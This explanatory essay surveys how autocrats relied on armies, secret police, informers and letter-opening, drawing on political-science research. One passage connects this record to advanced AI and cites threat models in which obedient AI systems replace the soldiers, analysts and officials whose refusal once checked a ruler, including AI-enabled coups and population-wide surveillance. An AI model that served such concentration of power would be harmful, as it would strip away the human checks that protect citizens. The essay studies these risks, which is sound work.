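# How autocrats and hereditary monarchs used concentrated power over force and information, and whether the record applies to a ruler who controls advanced AI

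## What did rulers need other people for?

An autocrat is a ruler whom no election, court or parliament can reliably remove or overrule. The word covers dictators, such as Joseph Stalin in the Soviet Union, and monarchs who govern in person, such as Louis XIV of France, but not monarchs like Britain's, who reign while elected ministers govern. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, reports that most people since the beginning of settled life have lived under autocracy, and that dictatorships still ruled roughly 40 percent of the world's countries at the time of writing. Almost all the rulers were men. The only woman in the book's postwar dataset was a regent who held power in Swaziland for a year while the heir was a child.

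Autocrats rule with two kinds of power. Coercive power is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it, through armies, police, courts and camps. Informational power is the ability to learn what others do and think, and to decide what they may read, hear and say. The two reinforce each other, since informers tell the secret police whom to arrest, and the fear of arrest keeps people from saying what they think. Both also require a large staff, including guards for the camps and clerks to open letters.

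Autocracies differ in who, if anyone, can overrule the ruler. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) classifies them mainly by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. In some countries, a ruling party or the officer corps controls these. Under personalist rule, one person does, and no party, army command or family council can overrule him. Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq is a standard example. Under dynastic rule, the highest office belongs to a family and passes within it by custom or law, as the Saudi throne does within the Al Saud.

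A ruling family can constrain the monarch. His brothers, uncles and sons often run the main ministries and command the armed forces, and in extreme circumstances they can dismiss him. Geddes and colleagues recount that in Oman in 1970, Qabus bin Said ousted his father, the sultan, at the family's behest and with British support, because the sultan was obstructing investment and development. Real regimes don't always fit one category, though. The Duvaliers of Haiti ran a personalist dictatorship that passed from father to son, and Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* treats personalism as something that rises and falls over time.

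Every autocrat needs the support of some people, though not everyone, to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call these people the ruler's winning coalition. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) describes the coalition that Bashar al-Asad inherited with the presidency of Syria in 2000. Asad had trained as an eye doctor and had no following of his own, but his father, Hafez, had lined up old comrades-in-arms, business leaders and officials of the ruling Baath Party to support him. Bueno de Mesquita's theory emphasizes the size of the coalition, because a ruler with few supporters to satisfy can reward each of them well and leave everyone else with little. Geddes and colleagues agree that the coalition is central but put more emphasis on who is in it. A junta of generals and a strongman's circle of friends may be equally small, but the generals are better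 able to restrain their leader.

### Two problems, and how dictators fall

Asad faced two dangers when he took office. Millions of Syrians might rise against him, and Svolik calls preventing this the problem of authoritarian control. The men who had just installed him might also replace him. This is the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, and it exists because a dictator rarely has enough resources to control a population without allies.

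Romania in December 1989 is Svolik's example of a failure of control. After years of severe shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timișoara, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and Ceaușescu could not put them down without the army, which refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and soldiers shot him and his wife after a summary trial.

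Rulers respond to the threat of popular revolt with some mixture of favours and violence. When uprisings swept the Arab world in 2011, Asad's government in Syria froze electricity prices and raised public salaries, and within weeks its forces were shooting demonstrators. Using violence makes a ruler dependent on soldiers, who can overthrow him as well as put down a revolt, and the more he depends on them, the more they can demand.

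Power-sharing is difficult for a different reason. A dictator and his allies have no equivalent of the courts and elections that usually hold democratic politicians to their bargains, and either side may resort to violence. The dictator can promise his generals a share of power and take it back when he is stronger, and their only real remedy is to remove him. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) conclude that sharing out money is therefore not enough, and that a ruler has shared power only when he has given the other side some means of punishing him for breaking his promise.

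*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) works through a small mathematical model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that makes the logic exact. Each member of a ruling group has a number that represents his power. Any subgroup whose combined power exceeds that of the remaining members can eliminate them, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. No one can make a binding promise not to eliminate others later. A group of two never lasts, because the stronger man removes the weaker. But three men with powers 3, 4 and 5 are safe together. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two would be next, so he refuses to join.

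If a fourth man with power 10 joins them, he is stronger than any two of the others combined, so no trio that includes him is stable. But the other three have 12 together, and they know that they can live with one another once he is gone, so they eliminate him even though he is the strongest. Acemoglu and colleagues liken him to Lavrentii Beria, the security chief whom the other Soviet leaders destroyed after Stalin's death in 1953. If a fifth man with power 20, comparable to Stalin, joins the four, all five are stable. The others can outweigh him only if all four combine, and the man with 10 will not help because he can see that the remaining three would then eliminate him. The numbers are invented, but the model shows how a dictator can be safe among people who would all gain from his death, provided that each has someone else to fear.

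Such arrangements often fail. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means that broke the rules, excluding natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 leaders whose manner of exit is clear, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

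The 68 percent is a share of rule-breaking exits only, which made up about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships, according to Gehlbach and colleagues' summary of Svolik's data. If the two counts cover the same cases, insiders forced out about 45 percent of all departing dictators. Svolik also calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one. Geddes and colleagues use the word only for overthrows by the military. Across all leadership changes, almost half involved the military and about a third involved open violence.

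Crowds can be dangerous to dictators despite the low count for uprisings, because dictators put enormous effort into preventing revolts, and the revolts that never happened are not in the data. The categories can also overlap, as in Romania, where the uprising succeeded once the army stopped shooting.

Some rulers become too powerful for their allies to remove. Svolik argues that a leader who starts as first among equals can gradually take more power while his colleagues, unsure that a rebellion would succeed, hesitate to act. Eventually they can no longer threaten him. Svolik expects this to be rare, but counts Stalin after the purges of the 1930s as an example. Such rulers tend to lose power for reasons that have little to do with their inner circle. Stalin's rule ended with a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi in Libya. Even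 these rulers still needed other people to carry out their orders, as Stalin did when he had Soviet officials shot by other officials.

### The four dependencies

A chief with a few villages can rule through his own household. Once a state outgrows that, the ruler has to rely on lords, generals, ministers or business leaders. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, note that these people can use whatever power he grants them to depose him. Past rulers depended on others for force, information, labour or taxes, and an orderly succession.

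Most plainly, a ruler needs armed men who will obey him and will not use their weapons for their own ends. Measures that help secure one of these conditions can undermine the other. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who took power in Tunisia in 1987 by removing his predecessor, kept the army small and underequipped so that he would not depend on it. In January 2011 he fled after weeks of protest, and the soldiers and civilians who had supported him worked together to move the country towards democracy.

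A ruler also needs people to keep him informed. He learns of plots, failed harvests and the mood of a distant province only through them, and they have interests of their own. Autocrats have given up competitive elections and an independent press, which inform democratic governments with little effort on their part, so they have to find substitutes. In a model by Peter Lorentzen that Gehlbach and colleagues review, a regime can gain from allowing small local protests because it learns from them what its subjects will not put up with.

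Rulers needed money to pay for armies and informers, and for most of history they got it by taxing what their subjects produced. This gave even people without political rights some influence, because a ruler who ruined his peasants also ruined his own revenue. The rich had more influence, and medieval kings used parliaments partly to manage opposition from the elite and partly to make taxes easier to raise. The main exceptions are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax or labour from their people.

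Succession threatens a ruler while he is still alive, because his supporters think ahead. Kokkonen and Sundell describe the dilemma. If an ageing ruler names no heir, the elite have little reason to stay loyal, since he cannot promise that anyone will reward them once he is gone. If he does name one, the heir has a strong motive to overthrow him and gains the means as his own influence grows. The economist Gordon Tullock thought that primogeniture, succession by the eldest child and usually the eldest son, eased both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and a young heir has time to wait. Modern dictators have tried to imitate it. Hafez al-Asad groomed his elder son Basil for the presidency. After Basil died in a car accident in 1994, Asad called his younger son Bashar home from London and spent his last years eliminating the men who might have stood in Bashar's way.

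Political scientists gathered this material to explain dictatorship, and people who work on artificial intelligence have begun to read it for another purpose. A ruler whose soldiers, analysts and workers were obedient AI systems might need none of the four. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this as a reason for concern in the document it published in January 2026 to guide Claude's behaviour, because people who grabbed power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extends the argument to succession, since AI systems might go on pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, extends it to information, with AI reading a whole population's communications for signs of disloyalty. No ruler has yet been in that position.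 The case for worry therefore depends a good deal on how needing other people affected past rulers, and on what those rulers did when they needed people less.

### What the evidence is like

The evidence comes from studies of single regimes, from archives where historians can read the original orders and reports, and from datasets that code many rulers in the same way so that scholars can compare them. Geddes and colleagues cover 280 autocratic regimes year by year from 1946 to 2010, and Kokkonen and Sundell cover 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

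All of this evidence has the same weakness, which is that rulers were not assigned to countries at random. If personalist dictators kill more of their subjects than juntas do, personalism may be the cause, or it may be that one man can take full power in countries that are already unstable. Evidence about institutions has the same problem. In China, rules of collective leadership held under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao but did not restrain Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping. Either the later rules worked or, as Svolik argues, they held because Jiang and Hu led evenly balanced coalitions, while Mao and Deng were far more powerful than their colleagues. On Svolik's view, the rules mattered only where the leader was already weak enough to need them.

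Secrecy also makes dictatorships hard to study. Small groups make decisions informally, legislatures ratify them afterwards, and dictatorships may deliberately publish false statistics. Archives help, but they tend to open after a regime has fallen, so the dictatorships whose inner workings historians know best are mostly ones that failed. Datasets also depend on judgement calls. Geddes and colleagues date Ghana's return to democracy to the election of 2000, when the incumbents first lost, while many analysts date it to the first multiparty vote in 1992. Such choices can change the results. Dictators last about seven years on average before being ousted, roughly half as long as the average regime, so a scholar who counts a dictator's ouster as the end of the regime will underestimate how long regimes last by about half.

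## How did rulers keep soldiers and police loyal?

A ruler needs armed men close to him, and any force strong enough to protect him can also depose him. In July 1958 the Iraqi government ordered troops towards Jordan, whose king feared that a revolt in Lebanon would spread to his country. The troops marched on Baghdad instead, overthrew the monarchy and killed King Faysal II and his family. In *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, Chin, Song and Wright (2022) use the coup to illustrate the risk of building up an army to guard against popular revolt.

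Most rulers looked for armed men who would lose something if the ruler fell, or tried to arrange their forces so that no one commander could act alone. Political scientists call such measures coup-proofing, though the practice is much older than the term. Rulers used them because good pay and punishment could not guarantee loyalty. A rival could always promise more money, and other soldiers had to carry out the punishment.

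### Soldiers without local ties

Some rulers hired or bought outsiders. A foreign guard had no relatives among the rebels and no claim to the throne, and the next ruler might have no use for him, so he had reason to protect the current one. The early Roman emperors kept a German bodyguard alongside the Praetorian Guard, whose men came mostly from Italy. When Praetorian officers murdered Caligula in AD 41, the Germans searched for the assassins and killed several suspects. Other Praetorians found Caligula's uncle Claudius and proclaimed him emperor, and he paid them 15,000 sesterces each. The emperor Galba dismissed the Germans in 68. He also refused to pay the Praetorians a bonus that their commander had promised in his name, and they killed him in January 69.

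In March 193 a band of Praetorians murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had ruled for less than three months and had tried to tighten their discipline. According to Cassius Dio, a senator who was in Rome at the time, two men then bid for the throne at the guard's camp, Pertinax's father-in-law from inside the walls and a rich senator named Didius Julianus from outside. Julianus won by offering 25,000 sesterces a man, and reigned for 66 days. The guard was the strongest force in the city, but the frontier armies were far larger, and when Septimius Severus marched on Rome from the Danube, the Praetorians abandoned Julianus. Severus dismissed them all and filled the guard with soldiers from his own legions.

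Muslim rulers went further and bought their soldiers as children. Mamluks were slaves from outside the Islamic world, many of them Turks from the steppe, whom their masters converted, trained as cavalry and usually freed. A mamluk owed his career to the man who had bought him, which made him loyal to that man but not to the man's heirs. Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt, built a large mamluk regiment. He died in November 1249 while a French crusading army was advancing towards Cairo, and his mamluks did much to defeat it. His son Turanshah then took the throne and began giving high offices to his own followers. In May 1250 his father's mamluks killed him. One of their commanders soon became sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

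Even after taking power, the mamluks kept the rule that their sons could not inherit their status. This rule stopped soldiers from becoming a hereditary nobility, but the political scientist Blaydes argues that it also encouraged each mamluk to plunder the state while he could.

The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans and raised them as an infantry corps, the janissaries. By the seventeenth century many janissaries had married, taken up trades in Istanbul and enrolled their sons, so the corps had acquired the local ties it was supposed to lack. Osman II blamed them for a failed campaign against Poland in 1621. When he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca the next spring, they suspected he planned to raise an army to replace them. They stormed the palace, put his uncle Mustafa on the throne and took Osman to a fortress, where the new grand vizier's men strangled him.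 The janissaries survived until 1826, when Mahmud II destroyed them after building up an artillery corps that would fire on their barracks.

Stories like these could simply be the memorable failures. To check for a broader pattern, Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long rulers in Western Europe and the Islamic world stayed in power. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but over the following centuries Christian kings came to last much longer than Muslim sultans. An earlier draft found that European rulers had shorter reigns at first, and dated the break in the European trend to when feudal institutions emerged.

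Blaydes and Chaney argue that European kings were safer from overthrow than sultans because of how each got their soldiers. After the western Roman Empire fell, European kings could not afford to hire armies and came to depend on landed nobles who fought for them. In a passage quoted by the economist Blattman, they write that the barons were able to constrain a king who abused his power. The sultans had inherited more capable bureaucracies and could import soldiers, so they had less need to bargain with local notables. On this account, the kings' weakness made them safer, because barons who could make a king keep a bargain had less reason to overthrow him. Meng and colleagues make a similar point about power-sharing in modern dictatorships.

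The comparison is hard to interpret because the two regions differed in many other ways. Primogeniture spread in Europe during the same centuries, while sultans often left several sons by different mothers and no fixed rule for choosing among them. Historians also disagree about whether "feudalism" describes any single system. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a contested concept* discusses that dispute, using the paper that makes this comparison as its example. Still, the sultans' shorter reigns count against the idea that an army of outsiders makes a ruler safe.

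### Rival forces

A ruler who distrusts his army can create other forces to watch it. Saddam Hussein had the Republican Guard, then the Special Republican Guard and a militia called the Fedayeen Saddam, all outside the regular army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin calls this counterbalancing. To study it, she compiled a record of the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories, as she explains in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021).

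Counterbalancing makes coups more likely to fail. De Bruin reports in Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela's military to remove its president* that a coup attempt is nearly twice as likely to fail against a ruler with at least three security forces as against one whose forces are more unified. This may be because plotters find it hard to coordinate with officers from other services, whom they rarely meet, or because soldiers in the rival forces have a reason to fight back. De Bruin (2018) examined sixteen coup attempts in detail in *Preventing Coups d'état*, and they mainly support the second explanation. A successful junta would probably disband a rival force or put it under army command, so members of that force have a reason to resist even if they care nothing for the ruler.

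Presidential guards seem to help more directly. For *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) collected data on what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Plotters who captured the leader were much more likely to succeed, and they were less likely to capture him when a presidential guard was nearby.

But counterbalancing does not reduce the number of attempts. Officers resent new forces that compete with them for money and recruits, and De Bruin finds that creating a counterweight raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her book, notes that she cannot rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. New militias and intelligence services are associated with more attempts, but new presidential guards and militarized police are not.

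Her case studies only partly fit that pattern. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone set up paramilitary police and kept power, while Modibo Keita of Mali built a popular militia and lost power to a coup in 1968. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard, a type of force that looks safe in the statistics, and soldiers overthrew him in 1966. A guard may be less provocative on average and still provoke an army that has other grievances.

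Whether a ruler gains overall depends on which of the two effects is larger. Suppose that 35 percent of coups fail against a single army and 65 percent fail against three rival forces. The plotters' chance of success drops from 65 to 35 percent, so the number of attempts would have to nearly double before the ruler was worse off. De Bruin's evidence suggests that the danger comes in the first year, and a ruler who gets through it is probably safer. But a coup researcher who reviewed the book for a journal of the Peace Research Institute Oslo remains unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

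The country may suffer badly even when the ruler survives. A coup that meets no armed resistance can be over in hours, but one that meets a rival force can grow into a civil war. The Dominican Republic's 1963 coup was bloodless, but its 1965 coup escalated into civil war. A failed coup can also leave a ruler who survives it with more personal power. Timoneda argues that this happened under Qaddafi in Libya.

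### Kin and loyalists in command

A ruler can choose loyal leaders for his existing forces instead of adding new ones. Brothers, cousins and men from his home town are obvious candidates because a successor would probably dismiss them or do worse. They may be bad at the job, but able generals and officials are more dangerous to him. Political scientists call this problem the loyalty–competence trade-off.

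The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained the danger with a model of a dictator and his vizier, or chief minister. Plotters ask the vizier to betray the dictator. A competent vizier is better at judging whether a plot will work, so he is better at choosing when to commit treason. One of the two economists described this in The Moscow Times as a "toy model", useful for understanding roughly how things work but not for precise forecasts (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, 2013).

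In a made-up example, a vizier gets a payoff of 4 for staying loyal. If he joins a plot, he gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. Half of all plots are strong and, with his help, succeed nine times in ten. The rest are weak and succeed one time in ten. A dull vizier can't tell them apart, so his expected payoff from treason is 0 and he stays loyal. An able vizier can recognize a strong plot, where his expected payoff is 8, twice what he gets for loyalty, so he joins the strong plots and rejects the weak ones.

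If plots without the vizier's help always fail, a ruler who hires the dull man is safe, while one who hires the able man loses his throne to 45 percent of the plots against him. But the able man runs the country better. Suppose he brings in 100 a year for the ruler and the dull man brings in 70. A secure ruler, with a one in five chance of facing a plot during the year, has a 9 percent chance of falling if he hires the able man. His expected income is then 91, more than the 70 he would get with the dull man. For a ruler with a four in five chance of facing a plot, the risk of falling rises to 36 percent and the expected income drops to 64, so he is better off with the dull man. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude, more generally, that weak and vulnerable dictators have the most reason to hire mediocrities.

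The ruler could keep the able vizier loyal by paying him more than 8. Threats work less well. The penalty for failure would have to exceed 50, five times the original, to deter him from a strong plot, and a ruler who already executes traitors can do little to increase the penalty.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a different reason for the same preference, based on how subordinates would fare without the dictator. A mediocre official has more reason to protect the dictator because he may owe him everything, whereas a talented one can expect the next government to employ him. Gehlbach and two co-authors are extending Egorov and Sonin's work to cover a right-hand man who can seize power himself.

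Saddam's army is the usual example of how guarding against coups weakens an army in war. In *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Talmadge (2011) describes how a ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty and may hold back the best fighters. Such a ruler also restricts training, takes decisions away from commanders in the field, and discourages officers from talking to one another, because officers who can coordinate an attack can also coordinate a coup. Saddam had run his army this way before Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Iraq had stronger allies and more and better weapons than Iran, yet most of the first six years of the war were a bloody stalemate.

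The Iraqi army later became more effective under the same ruler, Saddam Hussein. Iran captured the Faw peninsula in southern Iraq in 1986, and Iraq retook it in about two days in April 1988. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) used captured documents and new histories of the war to explain the improvement. Saddam had changed his view of which threats mattered most, and he changed his policies on promotions, training, command and information accordingly. Chemical weapons and American intelligence also helped Iraq in 1988, so the reforms don't fully explain its success. But the army was ineffective again in 1991 and 2003, after Saddam had returned to his old practices, which fits Talmadge's explanation well.

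South Vietnam's leaders generally promoted officers and commanded the army in ways meant to protect themselves politically, and most of their units fought poorly despite massive American aid. They treated the 1st Division differently, and Talmadge judges that it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. The 18th Division's record is harder to interpret. In April 1975, as the rest of the army was collapsing, it held the town of Xuan Loc for days against a larger force. President Thieu had let its commander, General Dao, do his job without interference, but Talmadge could not establish whether Dao had won his post on merit or by luck.

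So the trade-off can change. A ruler can have a competent army when he fears a foreign enemy more than his own officers. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam again feared the people around him more than foreign enemies. He put his younger son, Qusay, in charge of the Special Republican Guard and filled it with Sunni Arabs from loyal tribes and relatives from his home region of Tikrit. The force helped him survive repeated uprisings in the 1990s.

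### Secret police who know less and kill more

Coup-proofing also changes how a regime treats ordinary people. Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that autocrats face a "coercive dilemma" because coups and revolts require different kinds of security service to prevent them. A ruler who fears a coup wants several competing agencies staffed from a narrow group he trusts, while one who fears a revolt wants a single agency with informers in every part of society. Rulers tend to design their security services for whichever threat worries them most when they take power, and the organization is hard to change later.

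Greitens finds that the divided, exclusive services are more violent. Rival agencies share little of what they learn, and officers from one ethnic or social group have trouble recruiting informers outside it. When these services cannot identify the few people organizing opposition, they arrest and kill more widely. Their agents also have professional and social incentives to escalate. A unified service with good informers can warn or arrest an organizer before a crowd forms.

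Greitens's main cases are Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, three anti-communist allies of the United States that faced similar outside pressures but had very different records of killing. She drew on autocrats' diaries, security agencies' papers and interviews with more than 140 people. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's government brought its security agencies under a coordinating authority in the 1950s. *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (Greitens, 2013) records that his forces killed thousands of people in the early years of what Taiwanese call the White Terror, but that the regime executed almost no one in its last two decades. By contrast, *Coercive institutions and repression in the Philippines* (Greitens, 2016) describes how Ferdinand Marcos split up his security services to protect himself from a coup, and state violence rose steadily under his rule.

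From 1973 to 1977, Chile's new intelligence agency, the DINA, operated alongside the army, navy, air force and national police, with no authority above them to coordinate. In 1977 the regime moved to a single coordinated service. Violence in Chile was also high at first and fell later. But a government may kill fewer people because it has already killed, jailed or frightened off its opponents, so neither Chile nor Taiwan alone proves that the way security services were organized affected the level of violence. The Philippines is stronger evidence because violence there grew as the regime aged.

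In the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*, Greitens says that, paradoxically, the regimes most afraid of their people use less violence against them in the long run. Their citizens lose privacy but are less often killed. Not all of the largest services in her figures fit this pattern. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had one officer for every 166 people, compared with one for about 5,000 in Saddam's Iraq, and it is her model of a force that watched more than it killed. North Korea has even more staff per head than East Germany had, yet its human rights record is among the worst in the world, so a large staff alone evidently does not make a police force restrained.

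Other specialists accept much of the argument but question how widely it applies. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of the book, Risa Brooks doubts that rulers face such a stark choice. Hosni Mubarak avoided a coup in Egypt for three decades by striking a bargain with the army as a whole, and some communist governments in Eastern Europe controlled unified forces through party supervision. Brooks also thinks the argument may be circular, because a ruler who has found another way to control his army will not seem worried about coups, and a researcher may then count him as never having faced the dilemma. Joseph Wright points out that almost all the regimes in the book gave way peacefully to democracy, unlike most dictatorships.

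Brooks adds a case that supports Greitens. Syria's security services were divided and dominated by a narrow group. In March 2011 they brutally mistreated several teenagers in the town of Dara'a over fairly mild graffiti, and the resulting anger helped start a national uprising that nobody had foreseen.

### When troops refuse to fire

Soldiers who would fight a foreign army may refuse to shoot people in their own capital. In Petrograd in March 1917, men of the Volynsky regiment obeyed an order to fire on demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning they refused to go out again, killed their commander and went to other barracks to bring out more troops. Most of the garrison had joined them by nightfall, and the tsar abdicated three days later. Refusal spreads quickly because a soldier is less likely to be executed for disobeying when his whole regiment disobeys with him.

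According to Chin and colleagues, a soldier deciding whether to obey an order to act against a crowd weighs what he will receive if the ruler survives against how he will fare if he refuses and the ruler falls. A commander from the ruler's clan has more reason to obey because, unlike a career officer with no special connection to the regime, he cannot hope to serve the next government. Troops are also more likely to obey if they have little in common with the crowd, for instance because they belong to a different ethnic group.

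Counterbalancing the army with rival forces can protect a ruler from a military that might turn on him, but it can also leave him without the army's help during a mass uprising. In Tunisia, Ben Ali had favoured the police over the army, and the rivalry had alienated army officers from him. The police also did most of the repression, so soldiers had less reason to fear being held to account for their own crimes. When the uprising came, the army would not use force to save him, and the police could not save him alone. De Bruin cites research on Benin and Togo in the early 1990s that found similarly that counterbalancing made it easier for soldiers to ally with the opposition.

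In Syria, by contrast, many middle-ranking officers lived in military housing and had few prospects outside the army, and they saw the protesters as a personal threat. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had filled his security forces with loyalists, including his eldest son. These forces broke up a protest of about 20,000 people in 2006, and during the much larger protests of 2020 and 2021 they arrested at least 30,000 people. Incompetence matters less in suppressing protests than in war. A former mercenary who served under one of Qaddafi's sons in Tripoli recalled that his unit would kill three or four people at the front of a crowd and the rest would run.

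To test whether this holds more widely, Chin and colleagues scored every dictatorship from 1946 to 2010 on how far the ruler personally controlled his security forces. The score depends on whether he commanded them directly, chose the senior officers, purged and promoted by loyalty, and created armed groups loyal to himself. Large nonviolent protests began in only 3.8 percent of the years under dictatorship, and a sizeable rise in personal control (one standard deviation) lowered that yearly chance by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. In the 181 outbreaks the study covers, across 81 countries, rulers with more personal control increased repression more. The difference was large in the first year of a protest campaign and had roughly disappeared by the fifth.

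That is good evidence that such rulers can get troops to fire on crowds. It is weaker evidence that their troops refuse less often, because the measure of repression is a national human rights score, which does not count refusals. Chin and colleagues studied defection separately and found that personal control made it more likely once a protest was under way. Both results can be true, because a ruler who gives his favourites money and promotions gives them a strong reason to shoot, but also gives the officers he has passed over a reason to change sides.

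The result also fits poorly with Greitens's work. If services built around loyalists are bad at finding organizers, rulers who rely on them should face more uprisings, but Chin and colleagues find fewer. This may be partly because people stay home when they expect troops to fire, whether or not the police know who they are. Personal control of the services is also different from dividing them. In Turkmenistan, Saparmurat Niyazov filled the former KGB with loyalists and fellow clansmen, and it became a full ministry that crushed all domestic opposition.

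When favoured and neglected units split, the result is rarely a quick victory for either side. In Libya in 2011, members of Qaddafi's clan who dominated the air force and senior army command reportedly stayed loyal while other units defected. The rebels won only after NATO intervened. In Syria, the split led to a long civil war.

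## How did rulers watch their subjects and shape what they believed?

A ruler who finds the organizers of a revolt early enough can avoid ordering his troops to fire on a crowd, an order they might refuse. For most of history, rulers had little chance of finding them in time. They kept spies at court and heard from bishops, landlords and tax collectors, but could not listen to what ordinary people said at home. Postal services helped somewhat, because people now held private conversations by letter, and the letters passed through a few buildings that the state controlled.

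### Opening letters

In eighteenth-century France, a secret office called the cabinet noir, or black chamber, opened letters for the king. History Today's *The Black Chamber* describes six clerks working behind a Paris post office. They took an impression of each seal with a ball of quicksilver, melted the wax over hot water, and copied the letter. Then they made a new seal from the impression and returned the letter to the postbag. The postmaster general took the copies to the king at Versailles every Sunday.

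The clerks' main targets were foreign envoys and people close to power. Black's *State Papers Confidential* links the spread of black chambers to secret diplomacy, in which kings and rival ministers ran private networks alongside the official one. Kings also wanted to know what their courtiers thought of them. The duke of Saint-Simon, who lived at Louis XIV's court, wrote that one scornful remark about the king in an opened letter could ruin the writer without any inquiry.

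The Habsburg emperors had a similar office in Vienna. Letters addressed to the foreign embassies reached the Hofburg palace by seven in the morning, and secretaries there melted the seals while stenographers copied the text, according to SPYSCAPE's *Spy Secrets*. The office handled 80 to 100 letters a day, according to David Kahn's history of codebreaking, in a city that had more than 200,000 people by 1790. Such figures are uncertain. *Austrian Black Chamber* (Busse, 2017) notes that governments tend to destroy secret papers when an enemy approaches the capital, and foreign armies captured Vienna in 1805, 1809, 1938 and 1945.

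Opening a hundred letters a day was enough to watch ambassadors and a few dozen nobles, who were also the people best placed to overthrow a king, but it revealed almost nothing about the peasants, most of whom could not write. The practice was still useful enough to survive several revolutions. *The Cabinet Noir*, a Pall Mall Gazette article from the early 1870s based on a French postal employee's pamphlet, reports that officials opened letters under Charles X and Louis Philippe, and that the office grew more important under Napoleon III.

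### The Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, served the ruling Socialist Unity Party from 1950 until the regime collapsed in 1989, and tried to watch the whole society. In Spiekermann's *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), the historian Gary Bruce counts 91,015 full-time employees and 173,000 informers at the end, together about one in fifty East Germans aged 18 to 80. The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had about 7,000 employees before the war for a population more than three times as large, and it relied heavily on people who came forward to denounce their neighbours.

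The Stasi used denunciations too, and in 1955 between 30 and 50 percent of its major cases began with anonymous tips. Many tips were worthless. Bruce describes a 70-year-old man who reported his cleaning lady as a Western spy. Officers investigated her for a year before finding that he wanted revenge because she had refused to sleep with him.

The totals somewhat overstate how many people carried out the Stasi's surveillance. Its employees included typists and night watchmen, and in the district office at Perleberg only 24 of the 53 staff worked directly on surveillance. Stasi-Mediathek, the German Federal Archives' online collection of Stasi documents, puts the number of officers who ran informers at 12,000 to 13,000, which comes to about 14 informers each. More than a third of the informers either lent the Stasi a room for secret meetings or were known supporters of the regime, and people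 were presumably careful around known supporters.

The BStU, the agency that then held the Stasi's files, examined two groups, people registered as providing secret meeting places (IMK) and supporters known as GMS, after a historian argued for leaving them out of the count of informers. Its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) found that in 49 percent of 502 usable files on secret meeting places, no civilian had been recruited, often because the Stasi had rented the flat itself. Of 144 known supporters in the district of Nordhausen, 51 reported only on matters at work, but 43 also reported on people they met in their free time. The agency decided to keep both groups in the total, but warned that the Stasi had been counting files, many of which lay untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods.

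*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) counts only informers who actively spied. They made up 0.38 percent of the population in the average county, or about one person in 260, and the share ranged from one in 830 to one in 97 across counties.

Stasi officers chose informers for their contacts and generally turned volunteers away. An informer kept his ordinary job and met his officer in secret. Some believed in the cause and others wanted help with their careers. The historian Mary Fulbrook thinks that few had to be coerced, and notes that a person could avoid recruitment by telling a friend about the approach, because the Stasi would then lose interest. Bruce replies that it is very hard to judge how willing anyone was.

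Erich Mielke, the minister from 1957 to 1989, set out how to build a file in Directive 1/76. In *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of “Operational Cases”*, Mielke (1976) told officers to start with the places and groups that mattered most for security, work out "who is who" there, and recruit new informers where existing ones could not see enough. When a report aroused suspicion, officers often ran a preliminary check on the person before opening an "operational case". According to Stasi-Mediathek's *Richtlinie Nr. 1/76*, they questioned the suspect's family, friends and colleagues and drew up a plan of action. If they had only an anonymous leaflet, they opened a case against an unknown person and checked everyone who might have written it. A case could end in prosecution, recruitment of the suspect as an informer, or covert harassment, or the officers could drop it.

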